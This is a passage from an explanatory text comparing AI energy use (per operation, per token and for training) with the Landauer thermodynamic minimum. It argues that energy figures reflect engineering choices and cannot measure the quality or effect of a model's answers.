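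| Process | Estimated energy (joules) | Landauer minimum (joules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 9 × 10⁷ |
| One token | 0.008 | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training the model | 7.3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

If the assumed efficiency were wrong by a factor of 100, a single operation would still use at least about a million times the minimum energy. The ratios for a token and for training are much larger because they divide the energy of billions of operations by the minimum needed to erase only the final result. These ratios depend on the computing method as well as the chip, and a different method could in principle avoid most of those operations.

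The energy that AI uses today therefore reflects engineering: how chips move data, how many operations an algorithm needs and how much power goes into cooling. Takahashi and Hayashi also attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and hardware, not to thermodynamic limits. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of training computation more than halves the improvement from the next joule.

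The amount of directed change therefore cannot be calculated from the energy used. If an engineer moves a model to a chip that needs a tenth of the energy, its bits per joule rise tenfold, even though its answers and their effect on readers stay the same. Models of the same size also use the same amount of electricity to produce answers of the same length, whether those answers are right or wrong. Better hardware would not remove this difficulty, because the minimum energy is the same for a right answer as for a wrong one.

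Energy measurements are still useful for comparing two systems that do equally well on the same task, provided the analyst counts the same energy uses for both, such as idle power and cooling. But the analyst needs a separate test to show that they do equally well, and that test requires a goal and a way to score performance against it.
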